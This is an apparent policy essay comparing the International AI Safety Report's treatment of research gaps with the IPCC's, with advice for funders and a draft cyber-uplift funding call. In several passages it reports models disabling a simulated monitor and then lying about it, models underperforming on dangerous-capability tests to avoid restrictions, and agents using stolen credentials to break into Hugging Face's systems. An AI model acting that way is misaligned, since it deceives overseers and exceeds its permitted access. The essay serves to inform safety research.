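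Some policies ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting, disclosure rules and whistleblower protections. A government can require companies to report serious incidents before it knows whether stricter rules are justified, and the reports will help it decide. Such requirements still impose costs on companies, and their value depends on what the companies disclose.

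### How the report records a gap

According to the second edition's introduction, every section includes a passage on evidence gaps, along with updates since the previous edition and challenges for policymakers. Many IPCC chapters have no passage on evidence gaps. Those in the AI report are usually a paragraph or two long, so a reader can find them all in an afternoon.

The sections on risks describe the strength of evidence in everyday words such as "limited", "mixed" and "early-stage", whereas IPCC authors use a defined scale of confidence. This makes sections hard to compare. For example, a reader cannot tell whether "limited" evidence on labour markets is weaker than "mixed" evidence on AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional conversation).

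The passages usually explain why something is unknown, which many IPCC entries leave out. The passage on cyberattacks, for example, starts with the difficulty of measuring how well AI systems can hack. A test can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions during training. It can understate the danger if the model fails at a step that a human attacker could easily do for it, or if the testers do not bring out the model's full ability. After adding software that helped some models plan and use tools, outside testers reportedly found greater hacking abilities in them than tests before release showed.

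Bengio and colleagues add that counting real attacks does not settle the matter either. Attacks may have increased because criminals use AI or for some unrelated reason, or they may only appear to have increased because defenders have become better at detecting them. A researcher could design a study from this passage, for instance by comparing what a model achieves alone and with a skilled partner. The passage does not specify which comparison would be most useful, how many people it would need or what it would cost.

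### Gaps in three sections

The table below groups gaps from three sections of Bengio and colleagues' report by what prevents an answer: missing data, doubt about the method, lack of access to information or systems, or the systems in question not existing yet. The report does not classify the gaps, and some could go in more than one column.

| Section | Missing data | Method in doubt | No access | Future systems |
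|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risks | How much AI helps people make weapons; chemical risks in general; whether novices or experts gain more | Tests cover single tools, not the whole process | Evaluators publish results unevenly or withhold them | None stated |
| Loss of control | None stated | Where to set thresholds for mandatory safeguards; how capabilities combine | None stated | Detailed scenarios of harm; whether today's behaviour will carry over to later systems |
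| Risk management practices | How risks vary by region; how well safeguards work in practice; how to get companies to adopt them | How to measure the severity, frequency and timing of risks | How people use AI systems; whether companies keep their promises | How practices should change as AI acts more independently |

Laws and ethics account for much of the missing data on biological weapons. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with an AI model to people who attempt it with only the internet. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, and even research on the subject may breach national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

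Tests on substitute tasks leave doubts about the conclusions. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That is strong evidence about the model's knowledge, but a person who wants to make a weapon must also obtain controlled materials and equipment and carry out difficult work by hand. Early uplift studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks. Bengio and colleagues still list the effect on real weapons development as unknown, and they expect larger studies to be difficult because of their expense and legal constraints.

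Some of the missing information exists, but outsiders cannot see it. Evaluators may withhold results because publishing them could help an attacker, and governments classify much of what they know about other states' use of AI. This reason for secrecy has no close equivalent in climate research, where publishing a measurement of cloud feedback does not help anyone do harm.

Loss of control is a different problem because it has not happened. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. They judged that systems available by late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities, and report that experts disagree about whether it could happen at all. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated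 monitoring system and then gave false answers when asked about it.

Researchers do not know whether such behaviour will become more common, more skilful or rarer in later systems, and testing today's models cannot fully answer that. Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to decide when loss of control would be likely enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Researchers can help to estimate the likelihood, but how much risk is acceptable is a political judgement that research alone cannot settle.

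The models themselves may also distort the measurements, a problem climate scientists do not have with thermometers. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments some have scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A laboratory could therefore collect a lot of data and still underestimate the danger.

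Much of the difficulty described in the section on risk management lies with the companies. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically contain "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises particular safeguards if its tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether companies fully keep such promises. No standard external audits exist, and an earlier study found that companies had fulfilled voluntary commitments unevenly. The companies presumably know what they have done, so the problem is mainly that outsiders lack access to that information.

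In July 2026, the UN's new scientific panel on AI concluded that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves and that stronger independent evaluation is needed, according to *AI explained*, a summary by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. This finding adds weight to the same concern but does not fill the gap, because it establishes who does much of the testing and not whether the safeguards work.

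The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, about two months before it came out, which is a shorter delay than the IPCC's. Even so, when Bengio and colleagues refer to "current" systems, they mean those of 2025. Newer evidence may have filled some of the gaps they list or changed the questions.

### No order of priority

None of the three sections ranks its gaps, although the one on biological and chemical risks calls them "primary" and the one on loss of control calls them "key". The sections also give no priority to one section's gaps over another's, so they don't help a reader choose between a study of chemical weapons and one of chatbots' effects on lonely people.

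Bengio and colleagues treat this choice as a matter for governments, and list deciding how to prioritise AI's many risks among the challenges for policymakers. They had the authority to rank the gaps themselves, since no government could have stopped them. But more than thirty writers from different specialties would have had to agree on an order, which is as awkward for them as it is for IPCC authors.

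The report's focus on emerging risks is already a broad ranking of topics, because it includes loss of control and leaves the environmental effects of AI to others. Bengio and colleagues point to the Singapore Consensus for a more direct statement of priorities. In it, AI scientists from several countries set out what research on general-purpose AI safety should cover. Like the lists from Sydney and Bern, it is separate from the assessment.

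### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has its own body for assessing AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, adopted at a UN summit in 2024, and the General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, they serve until February 2029 and will report every year on AI's "opportunities, risks, and impacts". The International AI Safety Report covers a much narrower subject.

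UN offices describe the panel's mandate in terms similar to the IPCC's. UN News (2026) calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory" and says governments can use its reports when developing policy. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* refers to a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". The members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their countries.

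The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July 2026. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the panel's work is meant to inform. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), all 40 panel members wrote the report together, and they represent all five UN regional groups.

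The UN scientific panel's report is 59 pages, about a quarter of the length of the International AI Safety Report, and deals more with who benefits from AI. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* summarises the panel's warning that countries will not share the benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and international cooperation. The word "unless" lets scientists point towards a policy while formally stating only what will happen without it. The IPCC's chapter on Africa did much the same on research funding.

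In a statement on the UN's page for the report, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act "without delay". He took a side in the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues had left open five months earlier. He is free to do so, but his statement may make it harder for a government that distrusts the UN to see the panel as non-political.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His two roles should help the bodies divide the subject between them. They also mean that the same scientist oversees both accounts of what is not yet known about AI.

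## What the climate cases suggest to a funder reading the AI report

Each of the AI report's sixteen sections has a passage on missing evidence, but the gaps are not ranked by priority. Funders of climate research faced much the same problem. The table shows what happened to six sets of gaps in climate research.

| Case | Who wrote the research question | Time taken | Money | Did the report cause it? |
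|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | US energy department and modellers it paid; a national academy in 2001 | 5 years to 1990; 5 months in 2001 | About $40 million requested for the 2001 initiative | Not in 1990; in 2001, through the White House |
| Workshops in Sydney and Bern | IPCC authors and the WCRP | About a year | None to distribute | Yes for the workshops; unproven for any grant |
| 1.5°C | Applicants, on a theme from NERC and a ministry | 11 months | £964,000 | No, the request for a report did |
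| Greenhouse gas removal | Researchers in a 2014 article, then NERC | 3 years | £8.6 million | Partly, with the Paris Agreement |
| European Commission | 27 experts, then Commission staff or applicants | 52 months | €45 million and €18 million | Largely for the wording, less clearly for the money |
| Research on Africa | Few people; CLARE's teams on some subjects | Still open | $620 million over 30 years | No clear effect |

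In every case where research was funded, someone other than the IPCC had written the question. The two quickest cases took five and eleven months, and in both, politicians wanted an answer by a certain date. The careful, orderly procedure in Brussels took more than four years. These are only six cases, nearly all with British, American or European funders, and we cannot tell from them how often a gap in an IPCC report attracts money.

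### Ranking the gaps

IPCC assessments rarely ranked research gaps, so funders had to find a ranking elsewhere or make their own. In AI, the best-known candidate is the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 researchers from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore in April 2025, and the document came out the following month. It builds on the first edition of the AI report and sorts research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after release. Bengio helped plan the meeting, as did Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who both later advised on the 2026 report.

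The Singapore Consensus also identifies subjects on which rival companies and countries could cooperate, which is useful to a funder who needs their help. But it mostly lists topics within each area without ranking them, so a funder with £2 million would still have to choose among them.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower subject, AI risk modelling, which means tracing how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It lists open questions from a workshop of 22 experts, and separates those that lack data from those on which researchers disagree about concepts and those on which institutions have failed to coordinate. It also begins to identify which questions researchers must answer before others. For instance, a large survey of experts' estimates is poor value until someone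 has found a reliable way to get well-calibrated numbers from them. Ranking questions by what has to come first is easier to agree on than ranking them by importance, because nobody has to argue that their own risk is the worst.

An assessment body can also have a mandate to work with funders. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its functions include identifying and prioritising the scientific information that policymakers need. It may also encourage new research through dialogue with scientific organisations, policymakers and funders, though it does no research itself. The IPCC has no such task, although one reason the WMO gave for creating it was to close research gaps.

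According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), IPBES also differs from the IPCC in that it forms and dissolves working groups as needed and draws on indigenous and local knowledge. This flexibility made its work less consistent, and a 2019 review suggested that it needed to do more to inform policy. Its mandate therefore guarantees that it will talk with funders, but not that they will provide money.

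*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-authored, similarly suggested that an AI assessment body might have to hold workshops and publish research agendas in addition to reviewing papers, because there was so little research on the risks of advanced AI. The AI report's rule against policy recommendations would not prevent its team from meeting funders after each edition.

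But a ranking of AI research goes out of date quickly. The Singapore Consensus is nine months older than the 2026 report and more than a year older than the summer's incidents with AI agents. A funder would do better to hold a one-day meeting every year than to spend two years on a ranking.

### Advisers with something to gain

The people who wrote the assessment are good advisers because they know which gaps remain open for lack of effort and which several competent teams have failed to close, but they also apply for grants. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit, co-wrote the paper on risk modelling and led a chapter of the 2026 AI report, which SaferAI also reviewed. Another co-author of the paper, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, had developed one of the methods that Jackson and colleagues review, and they call it "robust and defensible".

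This is not improper, and anyone can check the names. But a funder who consulted only this group would probably end up with a funding call for risk modelling, just as the European Commission's advisers recommended high-resolution climate models that few centres besides their own could run. The Commission published its advisers' names but not who proposed which gap. An AI funder could easily publish both the names and the proposals each person made, and could invite a few people who think the favoured subject is a waste of money.

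AI companies make this problem harder than it was in climate research. Oil companies did not run the leading climate models, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. Universities are not clearly separate from those companies either. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, concedes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, depends heavily on industry funding and has industry researchers among its leaders. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can manage this. Such rules would help, but a funder should still consult companies mainly on whether a study is feasible and let others choose which risks to study.

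### Grants that fit the calendar

NERC gave its 1.5°C teams twelve months because the IPCC had a cut-off date. Many of the European Commission's four-year projects will miss the next IPCC assessment. The AI report comes out about once a year, so a four-year programme would span about four editions, and its first results might describe systems no longer in use.

Journal review also delays AI researchers less. The AI report's writers may cite work that no journal has reviewed if they judge it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. A team can therefore post a paper online weeks before the cut-off and still have it considered, whereas NERC's teams had to submit theirs to journals a year before the IPCC report came out. A study that misses the cut-off may still be in time for an interim update like the one in October 2025.

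Mistakes can also get into the report faster, so a funder could hold back perhaps a tenth of the budget to pay a different team to repeat the most important result.

Some questions need longer grants regardless of the calendar. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* mentions early clinical evidence, cited in the 2026 edition, that professionals who rely heavily on AI can lose some of their skills. Finding out whether the loss lasts requires following the same doctors for several years. Short grants also favour groups that already have equipment and staff, as they did in 2016. They suit measurements of what current systems can do, but are a poor way to build a new research group or study slow changes in people.

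### Testing what the report takes for granted

Britain's 2017 programme on greenhouse gas removal was useful because it paid people to check something the IPCC's scenarios assumed. A funder of AI research can look for similar assumptions. For example, company safety frameworks depend on tests before release being reliable, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

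The UN's scientific panel raised a related doubt in September 2026 in response to an incident that July. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI had used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes the panel as saying it remains open "whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them". Researchers can test this by giving a model a full description of its safeguards and measuring how often the safeguards still work.

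The nearest equivalents in AI to the IPCC's scenarios are the scenarios and forecasts that the 2026 edition takes from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. These are easier to check than climate pathways to 2100 because some describe the next few years. A funder could pay an independent group to compare them with events every year and find out which assumptions failed.

Researchers could easily see how much the climate scenarios relied on carbon removal by counting the 101 out of 116 that used it. Few assumptions about AI are as easy to see. Many are in company documents or in the design of a test, so the research may have to begin by finding them.

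### Subjects with few papers

Research on Africa's climate stayed scarce for decades, partly because so little already existed. The same could happen with AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They list how risks vary by region as a gap in knowledge. In Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, a critic warns that countries without their own AI research may have only the UN panel's account to rely on.

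A funder could reserve part of a call for teams in these countries. It would have a starting point, because the AI report's reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi. This would work better if some of the money paid for staff and computing, since a small institute may otherwise be unable to apply.

The number of papers is a worse guide for funders in AI than in climate research, though. Bommasani points out that the 2025 NeurIPS conference received more than 25,000 submissions, yet there was very little evidence on what people use the leading models for, information the companies have in their records. In biology, evaluators may have done a study and kept it secret. A lack of papers may therefore mean that nobody has tried to answer a question, that a company has the answer, or that publishing it would be dangerous. New grants help mainly when nobody has tried,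 so a funder should find out the reason before writing a call for proposals.

### Research and the decision to act

President Bush's climate research initiative of 2001 paid for good science, but he named no result that would lead him to accept limits on emissions. Governments could likewise fund AI research without naming a result that would lead them to act. The UN panel on AI warned in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

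A funder can ask applicants which decision their study bears on and which result would change it, though it cannot decide whether a government should act now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a similar idea from the researcher Luca Righetti, who recommends imagining a result that would persuade policymakers to intervene and working backwards to a practical test. In his view, a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If a model passes, people may therefore argue about what the result means unless they have agreed on this beforehand.

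Others reject the premise that governments must prove danger. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want AI developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Under that requirement, a lack of evidence would count against releasing a model, and companies would have to pay for much of the research that public funders now consider. Choosing between these positions means deciding who should bear the consequences of a mistake. More research can help people estimate how large the mistake might be, but they would still have to make that choice.

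### How AI changes the terms of a grant

A climate scientist can build an instrument or download satellite data, but an AI researcher often needs a company's permission to study its system, and the company can usually withdraw that permission. Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies send their test results, usage statistics and records of harm to trusted intermediaries, which would filter, combine and anonymise the data before passing them to researchers. Government AI safety institutes could be the intermediaries. Companies would still have reasons to share selectively, so Pouget and colleagues mention legal reporting requirements and protection from liability as possible incentives. A funder cannot impose either, but it could pay for an intermediary that would serve many projects, as a weather archive does.

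The systems may also change during a grant. In the year before the 2026 edition, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour, and agents have improved since then. A measurement of one model may be out of date when the paper appears, whereas a good measurement of a cloud in 1992 is still useful. A test that another team can run on the next model stays useful longer, so a funder should pay for the test's materials and instructions and insist that teams publish as much of them as is safe.

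Researchers also agree less about AI's risks than about climate change. Working Group I's last report drew on 14,000 papers, whereas Ho and colleagues worried that AI had no comparably robust discipline to resist political pressure. Ireland's representative objected that the AI report's interim version was too negative in tone. Experts also define the same terms differently. The UN panel defines "loss of control" as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which is broader than the AI report's definition. A project that counted incidents would find more under the panel's definition.

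A funder should therefore define its terms in its call for proposals. It could also pay people who disagree about a risk to design a study together, after agreeing on what each possible result would mean. This is slower than funding one side, but both sides would find it harder to dismiss the result.

### A draft call

No major AI funding call appears to cite the International AI Safety Report as the source of its questions, though smaller ones may. Even if one did, the citation might be weak evidence of influence, because the UK AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat and also funds outside research. The same people could have shaped both the report and the call.

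The report's passage on cyberattacks is a good subject for a trial, because it explains the problem but sets no task. Testers do not know how well a model's score when it works alone predicts what a skilled person could do with it. A call might read as follows, with invented sums:

> The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the difficulty of measuring AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The funder invites studies of what tests of an AI model alone reveal about what people can do with it. Each study must compare a model working alone, skilled people working alone and skilled people using the model, all attempting the same tasks on isolated practice networks. Applicants must state the smallest difference they aim to detect, how many participants this requires and which result would justify changing the test score at which a company adds safeguards. They must also repeat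 part of the study with a newer model. They need written permission to test a company's model, or may use one that anyone can download. A company may comment on the findings but may not block publication. A security reviewer may remove details that would help an attacker, but not the main result. The funder expects to support four projects of up to £500,000 each for twelve months, and will publish its advisers' names, their interests and the questions that each proposed.

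The sum determines what the teams can find out. Suppose that 30 per cent of skilled people complete a task without the model and 50 per cent complete it with the model. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, the number of people in each group is roughly

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² = 90

The 7.84 comes from choosing 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level. The two groups would need about 180 people in total, who would cost about £144,000 at £400 a day for two days. If the model raised the success rate only to 40 per cent, each group would need about 350 people, and the total cost would be about £565,000. Setting the limit at £500,000 therefore means deciding that no single project will look for an effect that small. Teams could still look for it together if they all used the same tasks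 and pooled their results.

It is already too late for newly funded research to inform the next edition of the AI report. If that edition appears in February 2027 and the gap between cut-off and publication is similar to last time, the cut-off for evidence will be about December 2026. The draft is therefore meant for the edition after that, assuming the series continues on schedule.

| Time from the cut-off | Date | Step |
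|---|---|---|
| 13 months before | November 2026 | The funder publishes the call |
| 11 months before | January 2027 | Proposals are due |
| 9 months before | March 2027 | Grants start |
| 3 months before | September 2027 | Teams finish the main trial |
| 2 months before | October 2027 | Security reviewers check the drafts |
| 1 month before | November 2027 | Teams post their papers online |
| Cut-off | December 2027 | Last month for new evidence |
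| 2 months after | February 2028 | The report appears; the grants end |

Going from call to grants in four months, as NERC did in 2016, requires the funder to recruit reviewers before publishing the call. Teams would use the last three months to repeat the trial with a newer model, and the result could go into an interim update. The report could leave out the studies, but companies and safety institutes could still use them to adjust their own tests.

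This call would leave part of the cyber gap open. There is not yet enough data to tell whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more, and a trial on practice networks would not provide it. Researchers would need records of real attacks from security companies and their customers, which would require a separate call with different partners and probably a longer timetable.

### Should there be an IPCC for AI?

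People often propose new bodies modelled on the IPCC. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), Hannah Hughes, who studies the Panel, lists biodiversity, chemicals and digital technology among the subjects of these proposals. (AMR is antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them.) Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed one for AI in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

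The best argument for the idea is political. Pouget and colleagues think that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped produce, and that the meetings build relationships useful elsewhere. They therefore recommended a UN report modelled on the IPCC's, with a cycle of several years, alongside an annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists. They advised against a purely scientist-led UN process because it might give up the UN's main advantage, the involvement of every government. The UN panel that governments later set up is closer to the process Pouget and colleagues advised against, since its members serve as individuals and report every year.

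Speed is the most common objection. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, calls time the biggest challenge. By its account, setting up the IPCC took almost ten years, and the first report came two years later. Ho and colleagues concluded that AI might need smaller, less formal scientific panels that can respond faster.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, objects on different grounds in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It argues that the IPCC suffers from groupthink, plays down positive trends and lets governments fill author teams with like-minded scientists. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite complaint, that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. Governments nominate IPCC authors, but the Panel's scientific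 officers choose them. Even so, the risk of like-minded author teams is real, and it would be greater in AI, which has fewer established findings to check an author's claims against.

The IPCC's record also gives reason for caution. Scott Bremer and Peter Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC "arguably faces an identity crisis". Pearce and Mahony note that emissions kept rising after 1988 and that some people ask whether small gains in certainty justify years of work by thousands of volunteers. They think designers of new panels must choose between global and local knowledge, and between presenting a consensus and showing where experts disagree. The IPCC has tended towards global knowledge and consensus. A similar choice would suit AI badly, because people in different countries use AI very differently and experts disagree about its largest risks.

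Some of the IPCC's methods are still worth copying. Bommasani, a member of the AI report's writing group, argues that the report summarises evidence well but that nobody has a proper procedure for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS to try one that borrows the IPCC's repeated meetings, preference for reasoned agreement over voting and fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. The AI report could adopt the vocabulary without any new institution, and a funder could then compare the strength of the evidence between sections.
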